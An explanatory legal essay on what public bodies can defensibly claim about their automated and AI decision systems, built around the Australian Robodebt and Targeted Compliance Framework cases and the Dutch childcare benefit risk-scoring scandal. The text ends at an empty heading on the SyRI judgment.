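# What assurances about AI behaviour public administrators can legally defend

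## What is an assurance about an AI system, and which legal duties must it meet?

Public bodies use artificial intelligence (AI) and simpler automated tools to sort visa applications, look for anomalies in tax returns, assess benefit claims and route telephone calls. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) states that United States federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them "high-impact". An assurance is a claim that a public body makes, and may have to defend, about how such a system behaves, for example that it is accurate, that it does not discriminate or that an official checks every result. Administrative law governs how public bodies use their powers. It applies to administrative decisions, which are decisions made under public power that affect someone's rights, benefits or interests. Courts enforce it mainly through judicial review,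 in which a judge examines whether a public decision was lawful, not whether it was the best one.

In February 2026, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) refused an application for permanent residence. The refusal letter disclosed the use of generative AI and gave an assurance that a human officer had verified all generated content. According to *When AI gets it wrong* (Powell, 2026), the same letter credited the applicant, a biomedical researcher, with job duties she had never performed.

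To make that statement responsibly, a department needs a log of which passages the software generated, because nobody can verify all of them without knowing which they are. It also needs a record that an officer with power to decide the application compared those passages with the documents on file. If a department tested its officers and found that they catch 95 of every 100 errors, that would be useful evidence about the officers, but it would not support a promise that somebody verified everything in a particular letter.

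### What the system does, and who receives the assurance

Some AI systems make decisions, such as IRCC's tools, which approve the eligibility part of certain straightforward visitor visa applications without an officer, according to *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026), the department's briefing for its minister to use in Parliament. Other systems recommend or score. Tomlinson and McGurk's *Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Law* describes a British tool that searches a trader's history of value added tax returns for unusual figures, which then prompt further investigation. Others draft or summarise text, such as the Asylum Case Summarisation tool, which the UK Home Office intended to go live in January 2026, according to the Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026).

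Lawyers and researchers classify AI systems differently. Cornerstone Barristers' *Decision making machines* (2026) separates decision support, triage and full automation. In *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026), Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues object to sorting systems by role alone, because a system that "suggests" may produce a single risk score or several paragraphs of prose. The objection is sound for legal purposes, because an official has to check these outputs in different ways. A score can be a bad prediction, whereas a summary can omit or invent a fact.

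The label "advisory" also doesn't settle how much influence a system has. The law firm Browne Jacobson advises in *AI in local decision making* that what matters is how officials decide in practice, and whether the workflow encourages scrutiny or passive acceptance. Canadian lawyers debate the same point about Chinook, a tool based on Microsoft Excel and used by the immigration department, IRCC. According to the International Bar Association's *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*, the department maintains that Chinook only displays case information in a friendlier form and neither makes nor recommends decisions. Bellissimo (2026), an immigration lawyer, replies that such platforms structure and filter what the officer sees.

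Assurances also have different audiences. The person affected wants to know what happened in their own file, and may use the answer to seek reconsideration or go to court. A court needs evidence that bears on the legal grounds before it. Parliament or an auditor usually asks about the volume, errors and cost of the whole programme. The public gets the most general assurances, through strategies, registers and web pages.

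Wording that satisfies one audience can mislead another. In November 2024, IRCC told the House of Commons that it used no external generative AI tools, such as ChatGPT, in support of decisions on applications (openparliament.ca, 2024). In its February 2026 briefing, the department likewise denies allowing generative AI in support of such decisions, but lists "generative AI for creating summaries" among its current uses. Both statements can be true if no officer relies on those summaries, or if a summary does not count as support for a decision. But an applicant whose officer read a summary would probably think it counted as support.

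The general assurance may also never reach the person it concerns. New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* describes a University of Toronto study that compared IRCC's published assessment of its visa triage system with thousands of posts in online immigration forums. The assessment stressed transparency and human oversight, while applicants were working out what had happened to them from other people's bank balances and waiting times.

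### The duties

Administrative law in most democracies contains some version of seven duties, though their names and scope differ. The Welsh Government's *Making good decisions* (2021) covers many of them in its list of grounds for judicial review.

Legal authority means the statute or other power that permits the body to decide as it did. If an Act lets "an officer" refuse a licence, a program that refuses licences without an officer needs a further legal power. In Canada, section 186.1 of the Immigration and Refugee Protection Act provides such a power for immigration by permitting automated systems to make decisions. Since 2017, Germany has allowed full automation only where the decision involves no discretion, according to Ferrari Zumbini's comparative study, *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process*. The Law Commission's *Fourteenth Programme of Law Reform* (2025) treats it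 as an open question whether a body in England and Wales may use an automated system to carry out a particular statutory function.

A public body does not gain a legal power it lacks because its AI system performs well. Abiri (2026) makes a related point in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* about alignment, the degree to which a model behaves as its developers and users intend, including in situations that nobody tested. A well-aligned system may pursue sensible objectives safely without settling what right anyone had to set and enforce them. Abiri is writing about public acceptance, but the legal position is similar. Robodebt, the Australian scheme for automated recovery of welfare debts, failed because it lacked legal authority.

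Officials who have discretion must weigh the relevant considerations and exercise that discretion in each case. A housing official who must consider medical need cannot rely on a score that leaves it out, and cannot refuse every applicant who scores above 70 if the statute allows exceptions. English lawyers call the second fault "fettering discretion". A public body may have a policy and use a tool to apply it, as long as someone genuinely considers unusual cases.

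The duty of inquiry requires a decision-maker to gather the information that a rational decision needs. In English law, it comes from a 1976 case about schools in Tameside. LexisNexis' *Judicial review and the Tameside duty* describes it as a duty to ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information to answer it. *The Tameside Duty Under the Adults At Risk Policy* (Kumar-Banerjee, 2026) discusses a recent application of the duty to how far the Home Secretary must inquire before detaining someone under immigration powers when there is already evidence of severe mental illness.

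The duty to give reasons requires a body to explain its decision well enough for the person affected to understand and challenge it. A body could meet this duty by writing "Your payslips cover two months and the rules require three", but not by writing "the model returned 0.31". German law generally requires reasons for written administrative decisions. UK common law has no general duty to give reasons, but specific statutes often require them, and courts demand fuller reasons when the consequences are more serious.

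Procedural fairness gives people the right to know the case against them, to answer it, and to have an unbiased decision-maker. JURIST's *Inconsistent immigration decisions reveal procedural defects in work permit applications* (2026) describes a Canadian graduate who left out language test results, was asked for them, supplied them and got the permit. If the officer had refused without asking, the graduate would have had no chance to respond. Automated sorting raises the same problem at an earlier stage, because applicants in Canada have no formal way to contest a triage classification and often do not know it exists. Cornerstone Barristers list new safeguards for automated decisions in the United Kingdom: information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention on request and a right to contest the result.

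Equal treatment forbids both open discrimination against an individual and unjustified differences between groups. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a rule that denies benefits to anyone out of work for more than six months. The rule doesn't mention sex or pregnancy, but it may disadvantage women who have taken maternity leave. Britain's Equality Act 2010 also requires public authorities to have due regard to equality when they exercise their functions.

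Accountability requires an identifiable public actor to answer for the decision. If a supplier's model misreads a medical certificate, the benefits agency cannot send the claimant to the supplier for an explanation.

### How closely courts look

Courts apply these duties with varying intensity. The usual tests for the substance of a decision are as follows.

| Jurisdiction | Usual standard | What the court asks |
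|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Irrationality, or unreasonableness | Could a reasonable decision-maker have reached this result, and does the reasoning hold together? |
| Canada | Reasonableness, under *Vavilov* (2019) | Is the decision transparent, intelligible and justified in light of the evidence and the law? |
| Australia | Legal unreasonableness, under *Li* (2013) | Does the decision have an evident and intelligible justification? |
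| United States (federal) | "Arbitrary and capricious", under the Administrative Procedure Act | Did the agency consider the relevant factors and rationally connect the facts to its choice? |
| European Union institutions | Good administration, under Article 41 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights, with review for manifest error | Did the institution examine the case carefully and impartially, hear the person and give reasons? |

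Alderton, in *Robust decision-making*, warns that the British label "irrationality" is misleading because courts do not intervene only when a decision is bizarre. Courts that defer on the substance of a decision also do not defer on every question. They will not uphold a sensible decision if there was no legal authority to make it, and since 2024 United States federal courts have no longer deferred to agencies' interpretations of the statutes they administer. British courts also review a decision more closely when it interferes with human rights, and ask whether the interference was proportionate.

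Even so, judicial review concerns legality, and judges seldom decide the merits afresh. In England and Wales, a court that finds a decision unlawful typically quashes it, and the public body then decides again, perhaps with the same result. Caputo observes that when US courts do examine substance, they often test whether a conclusion was plausible rather than correct. A public body can therefore win in court without proving that its system is accurate. Even if the system is accurate, the body can lose because it had no power to use it or gave the claimant no chance to reply.

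### Claims about one decision and claims about a system

An assurance may be about one decision, such as "An officer checked your file", or about a system across many decisions, such as "Our summaries are 98% accurate". These two kinds of assurance need different evidence, and proving one does not prove the other.

Suppose a department compares 1,000 machine-written summaries with their source files and finds a serious error in 20. If it then processes 50,000 similar files a year, it should expect about 1,000 summaries with serious errors, but it cannot tell from the test whose files will be affected. This is probabilistic evidence, which supports a rate or likelihood across many cases but does not settle any single case. An officer who carefully checks one file learns almost nothing about the other 49,999.

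Public bodies owe reasons and procedural fairness to each individual, so evidence that an AI system performs well on average is at best a partial answer to a complaint that they breached those duties. But unequal treatment may show up only when many decisions are compared. The duty of inquiry can apply both to individual cases and to decisions in aggregate. *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* examines whether claimants can use this duty, together with equality law, to challenge a public body's failure to collect aggregate information about its own decisions.

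Courts already hear claims about individual treatment and claims about whole systems, sometimes in one case. The UK Inquest Law Blog's *One faulty cog or a malfunctioning machine* describes a case brought by two men with serious mental health problems whom the Home Office had detained at Brook House immigration removal centre. They challenged their own treatment and also pleaded a separate "systems ground" about the safeguards meant to protect vulnerable detainees. The Divisional Court in England upheld police use of live facial recognition because clear safeguards and proportionality requirements governed its deployment, according to the New Law Journal's *Courts tighten scrutiny of AI and public power* (2026). That reasoning concerned the rules around the system and did not establish that the software had identified any particular face correctly.

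### Whether existing law is enough

One view is that the existing legal duties are sufficient and apply to machines unchanged. The law firm Pinsent Masons takes this view of the United Kingdom, where it regards long-standing public law as already regulating government AI. Scholars argue that the duties exist so that a citizen can test a decision against the law and the facts. No court asks officials to describe their brain activity, so it is unclear why a court should need the mathematics of a model, provided that the public body can give true and adequate legal reasons. Keeping one standard also keeps the public body fully responsible, whichever tool it used.

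Others think the law must adapt. The Law Commission, the statutory body that recommends law reform in England and Wales, argues that public law developed to hold human officials to account and that judicial review is poorly suited to automated decisions. Ferrari Zumbini takes a middle position. She finds that, across the legal systems in her study, the old guarantees survive but change in content, and new requirements of traceability and human oversight are added. She also points out that officials increasingly exercise discretion when they design the system, long before any affected person has a decision to challenge.

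Caputo's proposals for the United States are more specific. Agencies would keep a "Model and System Dossier" recording each system's purpose, versions, evaluation and monitoring. An important enough change to a model would count as a change to the rule it applies, and would require a new public process. Courts would defer to agencies that had audited their systems against set standards. This approach is attractive because an agency can often reuse one evaluation across thousands of decisions.

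Much of the disagreement is about whether lawsuits over single decisions will expose faults in systems. Tomlinson and McGurk report that very few British disputes over government AI have reached a full judgment, although the official register lists more than a hundred uses. People cannot easily challenge a tool when they do not know that it was used in their case. The Brook House and facial recognition cases show that existing law can apply to a system once a claimant gets to judgment, which suggests that improving access to evidence is more urgent than adding to the list of duties.

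Reform has been slow in any case. The Law Commission announced a project on public sector automated decision-making in September 2025, but the table of current public law projects in its *Annual Report 2025-26* (2026) does not include it. New Zealand's government asked its own commission for a similar review in April 2026, according to the New Zealand Law Commission's *Law Commission to review automated decision-making by government* (2026).

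Reviewing systems also disadvantages individuals if it replaces the review of decisions. An audit may correctly show that a tool errs in 2% of cases. If a court deferred to that audit without examining the individual decision, a claimant whose case was among the 2% would have no remedy.

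## Why did the Australian government's claims for Robodebt fail in law?

Robodebt, Australia's automated welfare debt scheme, ran from July 2015 to November 2019. The Department of Human Services operated it through Centrelink, which pays benefits, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for welfare policy. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, Justice Murphy (2021) concluded that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them.

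Officials had assured Cabinet that the scheme would not change how they assessed income and needed no new legislation. The government then wrote to hundreds of thousands of people, telling them they owed specific amounts. It later admitted in court that it had no legal basis for debts supported only by its method.

### From annual tax data to a debt

Under the Social Security Act 1991, a person's benefit depended on their income in each fortnight, which they reported to Centrelink at the time. The tax office's data gave the total an employer had paid over a longer period, often a whole year.

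Centrelink compared the two sets of figures before Robodebt too, but officers investigated the discrepancies. They reviewed about 20,000 files for each year, according to Accountants Daily's *Robodebt report casts doubt on legality of ATO data exchanges*, and the new system was meant to reduce or preferably remove human involvement. The Parliament of Australia's *Data matching*, a Senate committee report, describes how the department stopped requiring an officer to verify a person's income and left that task to the person. Figures in the Australian Government's response to a later public inquiry add up to about 1.15 million reviews under the scheme's successive versions.

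The program took a person's pay from the tax data and divided it equally among the fortnights it covered. It compared each average with the income the person had reported for that fortnight. If the average implied an overpayment, the system sent a letter asking the person to confirm or update their income by a deadline. If they did not reply, or could not produce enough payslips or bank statements, the system treated the average as their real income and sent a second letter stating a debt. The government could then take the money from the person's tax refund or bank account, and could add a penalty.

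In a simplified example with made-up figures, someone earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses the job and receives a benefit for the other 13. While on the benefit, they truthfully report no income. Their pay for the year is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. In this example, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$150 a fortnight.

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
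|---|---|---|
| Actual income per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged income per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Correct cut in benefit | No benefit drawn | A$0 |
| Cut in benefit using the average | No benefit drawn | A$425 |

The last figure is half of the A$850 difference between A$1,000 and A$150. Over 13 fortnights, averaging produces a false overpayment of A$5,525, although the person received exactly what the law allowed.

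A second hypothetical person earned A$1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights, drew benefit in 13 of them and reported no income. This person also earned A$26,000 in total, but was actually overpaid A$5,525. The tax total and the arithmetic are correct for both people, but Centrelink cannot use them to tell which person owes money.

Averaging works for people with steady pay, but many people who need benefits do not have it. Murphy wrote that this should have been obvious to the senior officials and ministers responsible. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, adds that data the departments already held contradicted the assumption of stable income.

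### What officials said and what lawyers had told them

In late 2014, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned that averaging might not be consistent with the Act, which required attention to actual fortnightly income. The department's policy advice was also that a debt calculated this way might be wrong. In February 2015 Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services, signed a briefing that said the proposal would need legislation.

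By 3 March, the draft Cabinet proposal said no legislation was required. It did not mention averaging and contained this assurance: "The new approach will not change how income is assessed or overpayments calculated." A Cabinet committee approved it on 25 March as part of a package that the government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years. This account comes from the *Report* (2023) of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by former judge Catherine Holmes. Justice Beach (2026) quotes it at length in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. The inquiry found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled, because he did not ask why the legal position had reversed within weeks.

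In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, concluded that the scheme was operating consistently with the legislation. The Royal Commission found that officials had deceived the Ombudsman to obtain this conclusion. They had said that the 2014 advice concerned a different proposal, and had withheld the instructions to the lawyers that would have shown otherwise.

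The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it. It found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officers while they prepared the Cabinet proposal, and that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It found that the other four, including Morrison, had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

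By the end of May 2017, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could reconsider Centrelink's decisions on their merits, had rejected averaging in about 29 cases. The government kept using the method and did not appeal to a court that could have settled the question. In July 2017 the barrister Peter Hanks told a conference that averaging was unlawful, and a departmental lawyer passed a summary to the head of Human Services, according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz gave Social Services advice that put the whole scheme in doubt, but Social Services did not share it with the department running the scheme, as Lawyers Weekly reports.

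In March 2019 the government's solicitor advised that the scheme was probably unlawful. Madeleine Masterton, a Melbourne woman, had challenged her A$40,000 debt in the Federal Court. Human Services then dropped the debt, avoiding a ruling on averaging, according to InDaily's *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt* (2022). Stuart Robert, who became the responsible minister in May 2019, told the Royal Commission that his department did not give him the solicitor's advice when he took office. He denied dismissing later advice that the scheme was illegal and said he took it to the prime minister "within two hours", according to InDaily's *Morrison Govt minister denies dismissing advice that robodebt was illegal* (2023). In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, concluded that debts based solely on averaging had no proper legal basis.

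### The Amato case and the class action

Deanna Amato received A$2,882.20 of Austudy, a benefit for students, between April and June 2012. In March 2018 Centrelink claimed back A$2,924.28, more than she had received, and added a penalty of about 10 per cent. It had calculated the debt by averaging a year's pay from a café. Centrelink sent its letters to her old address. She was no longer on benefit, so she had no duty to report that she had moved. She learned of the debt in January 2019, after the government had taken her whole tax refund of A$1,709.87.

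When she complained, the department carried out what it called a "quality compliance check". According to *Written Submissions of the Applicant* by her solicitor, Brumby-Rendell (2019), the check found that the calculation included a fortnight for which she had received no Austudy. An officer corrected that mistake but kept the averaging, and issued a new demand for A$2,754.82, including the penalty. Centrelink used its legal powers to get details of her actual earnings from her former employer and her bank only after she went to court. These showed an overpayment of A$1.48, according to Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019).

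The case ended on 27 November 2019 with orders that both sides had agreed to. The government conceded that the averaged debt, the penalty and the seizure of the refund were unlawful. The order, quoted in The Canberra Times, said the decision-maker had "no probative material" to support the assumption that she had earned her income evenly. Because the government conceded, no judge heard full argument on the scheme, but the same Act and method of calculation applied to everyone whose debt was based on averaging alone.

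A class action had begun eight days earlier. During the case, the government announced that it would refund what it had collected on averaged debts and cancel the rest. In June 2021 Murphy approved a settlement of A$112 million on top of those refunds. He called the scheme "a massive failure of public administration", but saw little evidence that ministers or officials had known it was unlawful.

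The Royal Commission's documents changed that assessment. Two class members applied to appeal, relying on misfeasance in public office, a civil wrong that requires an official to have known of, or been recklessly indifferent to, both an act's illegality and the harm it would do. The government settled again in September 2025, agreeing to pay up to A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation. Beach approved the agreement in June 2026 and set aside the 2021 settlement orders. In his view, if the lack of a legal basis was not clear in March 2015, it certainly was by 2017. SBS reports that about 125,000 registered claimants will share the compensation.

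Carney, drawing on the Royal Commission, counts 794,000 debts against 526,000 people and puts the eventual cost to the government at A$2.4 billion. The courts' figure for the number of people is lower.

### Would a lower error rate have made the debts lawful?

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that averaging neither produced accurate results nor complied with the law on income. These are separate faults, so a more accurate program would not necessarily have been legal. The debts had several legal defects, and accuracy affects each one differently.

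The government lacked legal authority for its claims. Under the Act, a benefit payment becomes a debt "if, and only if" a provision expressly makes it one, and the relevant provision applied to people who had not been entitled to the payment. Entitlement depended on income in a particular fortnight. Brumby-Rendell pointed out that the Act allows officials to spread income over longer periods for specific purposes, and argued that it therefore ruled out doing so for any others. Parliament could have added averaged debts to those purposes, a possibility recognised in the 2014 advice. The government would then have had the authority it lacked, but the averages would have been no more accurate.

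The penalty is a clearer example. The Act allowed a penalty only if a person had failed to give information the law required, or had knowingly or recklessly given false information. Even if Amato had owed the full debt, its size could not have shown that she had done either.

The government also lacked evidence of a debt in the particular case. In a narrow declaration on this in 2021, Murphy held that a debt was invalid if officials had relied solely on averaged tax data and had no evidence that the person was likely to have earned a constant fortnightly income, "or other evidence to support the Assumption". An officer who held a contract showing a fixed salary would therefore have been in a stronger position, even using the same arithmetic.

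Better information could have cured this defect if it was about the person concerned. Even with proof that averaging was right for 90 per cent of recipients, the department would not have known whether it was right for a particular student with a café job. The words "other evidence" could arguably include very strong statistics about people in similar jobs, but no court ruled on that in the Robodebt cases. Centrelink also had little excuse for relying on statistics, since it had the power to ask employers and banks for the real figures.

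Finally, the scheme moved the burden of proof to recipients, some of whom had to find payslips from employers they had left years earlier. If someone did not answer the first letter, the system treated the average as confirmed. Amato's lawyers argued that this was unlawful in itself. The government's concessions did not include this point, but Carney lists it among the scheme's illegalities.

It can be reasonable to ask people to explain a discrepancy, because they usually know more about their own work than Centrelink does. Murphy thought class members' claims were weak where Centrelink had worked out the debt from payslips and bank statements they supplied after receiving a Robodebt letter. About 202,000 of the 648,000 people in the class action were in this position or a similar one and received nothing from the 2021 settlement. His view suggests that averaging may have been an acceptable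 reason to ask a question, even though it did not prove a debt.

With a lower error rate, fewer people would have had to disprove a false debt, but a person's failure to respond would still not have been evidence that they owed the money. The reversed burden of proof also makes an error rate hard to trust if it counts only the debts that people successfully dispute. Such a rate would have counted Amato's debt as correct for almost eleven months, because she did not know it existed.

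In the class action, the government argued that it could keep money from people who had in fact been overpaid, even though its original calculation was invalid. The applicants replied that Australian law recognised no such defence. The case settled before the court decided the point, and by then the government had already promised the refunds.

### A program that followed its instructions

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework shows how an automated system can be unlawful without miscalculating anything. Since 2018, it has penalised job seekers who repeatedly miss compulsory tasks such as job applications and appointments. They build up demerit points and can eventually enter a "penalty zone", where a third failure without a reasonable excuse means their benefit is cancelled and they must wait four weeks and apply again.

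Until 2022, the law required the decision-maker to reduce or cancel the payment once these conditions were met. An official at Services Australia, the successor to the Department of Human Services, judged whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If the official recorded that there was none, the computer cancelled the payment.

In April 2022 Parliament changed "must" to "may", so officials also had to consider whether cancellation was appropriate in the particular case. The explanatory material for the amendment gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but attends later the same day. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, which was responsible for the policy, did not change the software, which continued to cancel payments as soon as an official recorded that there was no reasonable excuse.

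The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found this unlawful. It affected 964 people between April 2022 and July 2024, when the department paused these cancellations. The Ombudsman's conclusion is an opinion and not a court judgment, but the department itself had reported that cancellations were happening without the consideration the new law required.

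The department believed that the amendment reflected existing practice, so it made no changes. Its policy staff thought the lawyers understood how the automation worked, and the lawyers thought the policy staff understood the implications of the new wording. The agencies' quality checks did not find the problem either.

This case lacked some of Robodebt's features. Social security law expressly allowed the department to arrange for computer programs to make decisions. An official examined each person's excuse before the computer acted, so the department could truthfully have said that a human was involved in every case. But the official answered only one of the two questions now required by law, and nobody answered the other.

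An error rate would not have revealed the unlawful cancellations. Testers who compared the program's cancellations with its specification could have found that every one was correct, because the specification still used the word "must". Such tests can catch ordinary software faults. In 2020, for example, the department's technical staff found an error that had kept an estimated 1,165 people in the penalty zone for too long. To find the unlawful cancellations, somebody had to compare the specification with the amended Act.

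Some of the 964 might have lost their payments even if an official had considered their circumstances properly. That would be relevant to what they are owed, but it does not make the original decisions lawful. Parliament had entitled each of them to a chance to persuade an official that cancellation was the wrong response, and they did not get that chance.

### What applies to systems that learn

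Robodebt divided and compared numbers according to fixed rules, and the compliance software cancelled a payment whenever an official made a certain entry. Neither system was trained on past cases, as a learning model would be.

All of these legal defects could recur with a model that learns from data. Suppose that Centrelink replaced averaging with a model that estimated fortnightly income from a person's occupation, employer and the time of year. It might be much more accurate than dividing annual income by 26, but it would still estimate one person's earnings from other people's. If the department demanded money whenever somebody failed to disprove the estimate, it would face the same objections about evidence and burden of proof that Amato's lawyers raised. A model trained on decisions made before April 2022 could also keep recommending cancellation as though it were still mandatory.

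People may not be able to find faults in a trained model the way they found Robodebt's. Anyone who understood Robodebt's method could find the fault by working through one case, and be confident that the same reasoning applied to every debt that rested on averaging alone. A trained model may have no comparable rule for a lawyer to compare with the statute. One bad result does not show how many others are bad, or that they are bad for the same reason. To find out what the system usually does, officials and claimants would need a behavioural evaluation, which is a test that gives the model many inputs and counts how often it behaves in a specified way.

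It is also harder to tell whether a newer system has exercised discretion. The compliance software plainly did not consider anybody's circumstances. A language model could produce a paragraph about the missed appointment, the person's health and the effect of losing the payment that might look just like an official's reasoning. The Ombudsman's guidance says that Australian courts have not clearly settled whether discretionary decisions must always be made by a person, and advises agencies to get independent legal advice before automating one.

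## What did the Dutch benefits scandal show about risk scores?

The Dutch tax authority, which also pays childcare benefit, used a model that learned from past cases. Unlike Robodebt, which calculated debts, the model gave each application a risk score, and officials checked the highest-scoring applications. The tax authority could therefore say that the score only selected cases and an official decided, as many public bodies say about similar tools. That was broadly true, but the model discriminated against people without Dutch nationality and was part of a system that wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

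### How the model selected applications

Childcare benefit covers part of the cost of registered childcare, from a third for families on high incomes to 96 per cent for some on low incomes. The tax authority pays it in advance and works out the exact entitlement later, so parents who have received too much owe money back. In 2013 the authority introduced a "risk classification model" to catch mistakes before they grew into large debts.

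Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (2020), a report by the Dutch data protection regulator, describes how the model worked. The tax authority trained it on examples of correct and incorrect applications to produce a scorecard that assigned points to several dozen indicators, such as the distance between a family's home and the childcare provider. Each month, the model used the scorecard to give each new application a score between 0 and 1. The more an application resembled past incorrect ones, the higher its score. An employee told the regulator that officials checked the 100 highest-scoring applications. The tax authority said that officials in principle checked every application above 0.8, plus the highest-scoring ones below that. Most other applications went through automatically.

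One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Dutch citizens with a second nationality counted as Dutch, and everyone else counted as non-Dutch, whatever their nationality. Being non-Dutch raised the score, although the head of the benefits department said it was never enough on its own to produce a high one.

Nationality does matter for childcare benefit, because foreign parents qualify only if they live in the Netherlands lawfully. But the model had no indicator for lawful residence. A German registered with a Dutch municipality and an American with a valid residence permit could both qualify, yet the model raised both their scores.

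Officials who received a selected file could check the details, telephone the applicant or write to ask for documents, which could delay the payment. They did not know why the model had selected the file, so they could not tell a parent what had looked wrong or notice that nationality had contributed to its selection. Withholding the reasons for a score has some merit, because an official who knows them may look only for the problems they point to.

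### What the regulator found

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. The regulator concluded that this article did not apply to the risk model because an official assessed each selected application, so the assurance that an official decides was a good defence on this point.

Manual review by officials was no defence to the charge of discrimination. The Dutch data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, found that non-Dutch applicants were more likely to be checked manually than Dutch applicants in similar circumstances. It treated this as a disadvantage in itself, without asking whether officials then decided the files wrongly. The tax authority had to justify the difference and could not, because it could have used an indicator that combined nationality with residence status, which would have predicted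 entitlement more accurately and relied less on nationality.

The tax authority had also given the regulator a false assurance. In July 2017 it stated that it did not use nationality to select applicants for extra checks. In April 2019 the head of the benefits department admitted that the July 2017 statements had been incorrect or incomplete. The authority was more careful with the National Ombudsman, who opened an investigation into the risk profiles in 2018. It told him that a *second* nationality was not a reason for selection. This was accurate, but a reader could easily have concluded that nationality played no part.

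The regulator could confirm that the model included the nationality indicator from March 2016 to October 2018. The tax authority said it had used the indicator since 2013, but it had no records of the earlier training. The authority removed the indicator after retraining showed that nationality no longer helped to predict errors. The same procedure would have kept the indicator if nationality had still helped.

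In *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), the Dutch regulator Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens fined the finance minister €2.75 million. The fine covered the nationality indicator, the use of nationality in investigations of organised fraud, and the tax authority's unnecessary storage of Dutch citizens' second nationalities. The minister accepted all the findings.

Officials found files for the fraud investigations by searching databases, rather than having the model select them. In one case, they retrieved the details of all 6,047 applicants with Ghanaian nationality. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the original suspicion concerned 120 to 150 people. The officials' own analysis found no link between nationality and abuse of the benefit, and suggested that the cases shared a location instead.

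Amnesty International regards nationality as one component of ethnicity, so it calls the risk model racial profiling. The regulator found no proof that the tax authority had intended to distinguish by race or could have foreseen such an effect. Their disagreement about race may matter less to a public body defending a similar model, because unjustified discrimination by nationality was enough to make this one unlawful.

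The regulator may also reconsider the defence that succeeded. In August 2025 it asked the tax authority for a plan to test whether its selection tools comply with Article 22, according to Ministerie van Financiën's *Reactie n.a.v. brief AP over geautomatiseerde selectie en het voorkomen van discriminatie* (2025), a briefing for the responsible minister.

### How much of the harm came from the model

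In the Netherlands, the biased choice of files to check did more damage than it would have if checks had only corrected mistakes. A family whose file was checked could have to repay all the benefit it had received because of a missing signature on a childcare contract, or a late or incomplete payment of the parent's own share of the costs.

The tax authority based this on the statute governing income-related benefits. According to the University of Antwerp, the authority read the law as ruling out any reduction for proportionality, and the highest administrative court repeatedly upheld that reading. The court abandoned it only in October 2019. The University of Antwerp puts the average demand at between €27,500 and €30,000.

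If a mother received €12,000 for a year's childcare and could not prove that she had paid the last €200 of her own share, the tax authority could demand the whole €12,000 back. If it had also labelled her a fraudster, it would by default have refused to let her repay in instalments, because she owed more than €3,000. Officials applied that threshold without checking whether the parent had acted deliberately.

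Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer. Amnesty International's account draws on *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), the December 2020 report of a parliamentary inquiry. *Ongekend onrecht* found that for years parents had no real chance of proving their innocence. The tax authority also had to show that its fraud detection paid for itself, which gave it a reason to recover as much money as possible.

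Under such strict rules, the choice of which files to check largely determines which families lose the benefit. Suppose one file in five contains a minor error, among Dutch and non-Dutch families alike. If officials check 50 of every 1,000 Dutch families and 100 of every 1,000 non-Dutch families, they will take the benefit away from 10 Dutch families and 20 non-Dutch ones. Non-Dutch families then lose the benefit twice as often, even though officials treat every file they check identically.

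Accounts differ on how much of the harm the model caused. The University of Antwerp gives algorithms a large role, and states that when the model flagged people, the tax authority stopped their payments without any assessment by an official. The regulator found that officials did assess these files. Its account is more reliable on this point because it inspected the tax authority's systems and questioned its staff. Amnesty International focuses on the model but explicitly does not attribute all the harm to it.

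Many of the best-known cases began with investigations of childcare agencies, not with the risk model. A special team opened these investigations after tips from the police, health services and other parts of the tax authority, and then pursued the parents who used the agencies. The tax authority said that this team sometimes looked up parents' risk scores but did not use the model to choose its cases. If the model sent officials 100 applications a month, it would have sent them about 8,400 between 2013 and 2019. By mid-2021, some 42,000 parents had come forward as victims. This comparison suggests that many families got into trouble without being selected by the model, but it is rough, because the tax authority's own description of the selection rule included no monthly limit.

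Choosing files at random would have removed the bias from the tax authority's selection, but parents with a missing signature would still have had to repay everything. A proportionate repayment rule would have prevented most of the financial ruin without stopping the extra checks on non-Dutch parents. A second parliamentary inquiry blamed parliament, the government and the courts in its 2024 report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law").

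The government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it had wrongly accused. About 19,000 had received this by mid-2021, but Amnesty International reported that the procedure was so complex that some would wait years. Amnesty also objected that the payment included nothing for discrimination by the model. A parent claiming for that would have needed to know how the model had scored them.

### The SyRI judgment

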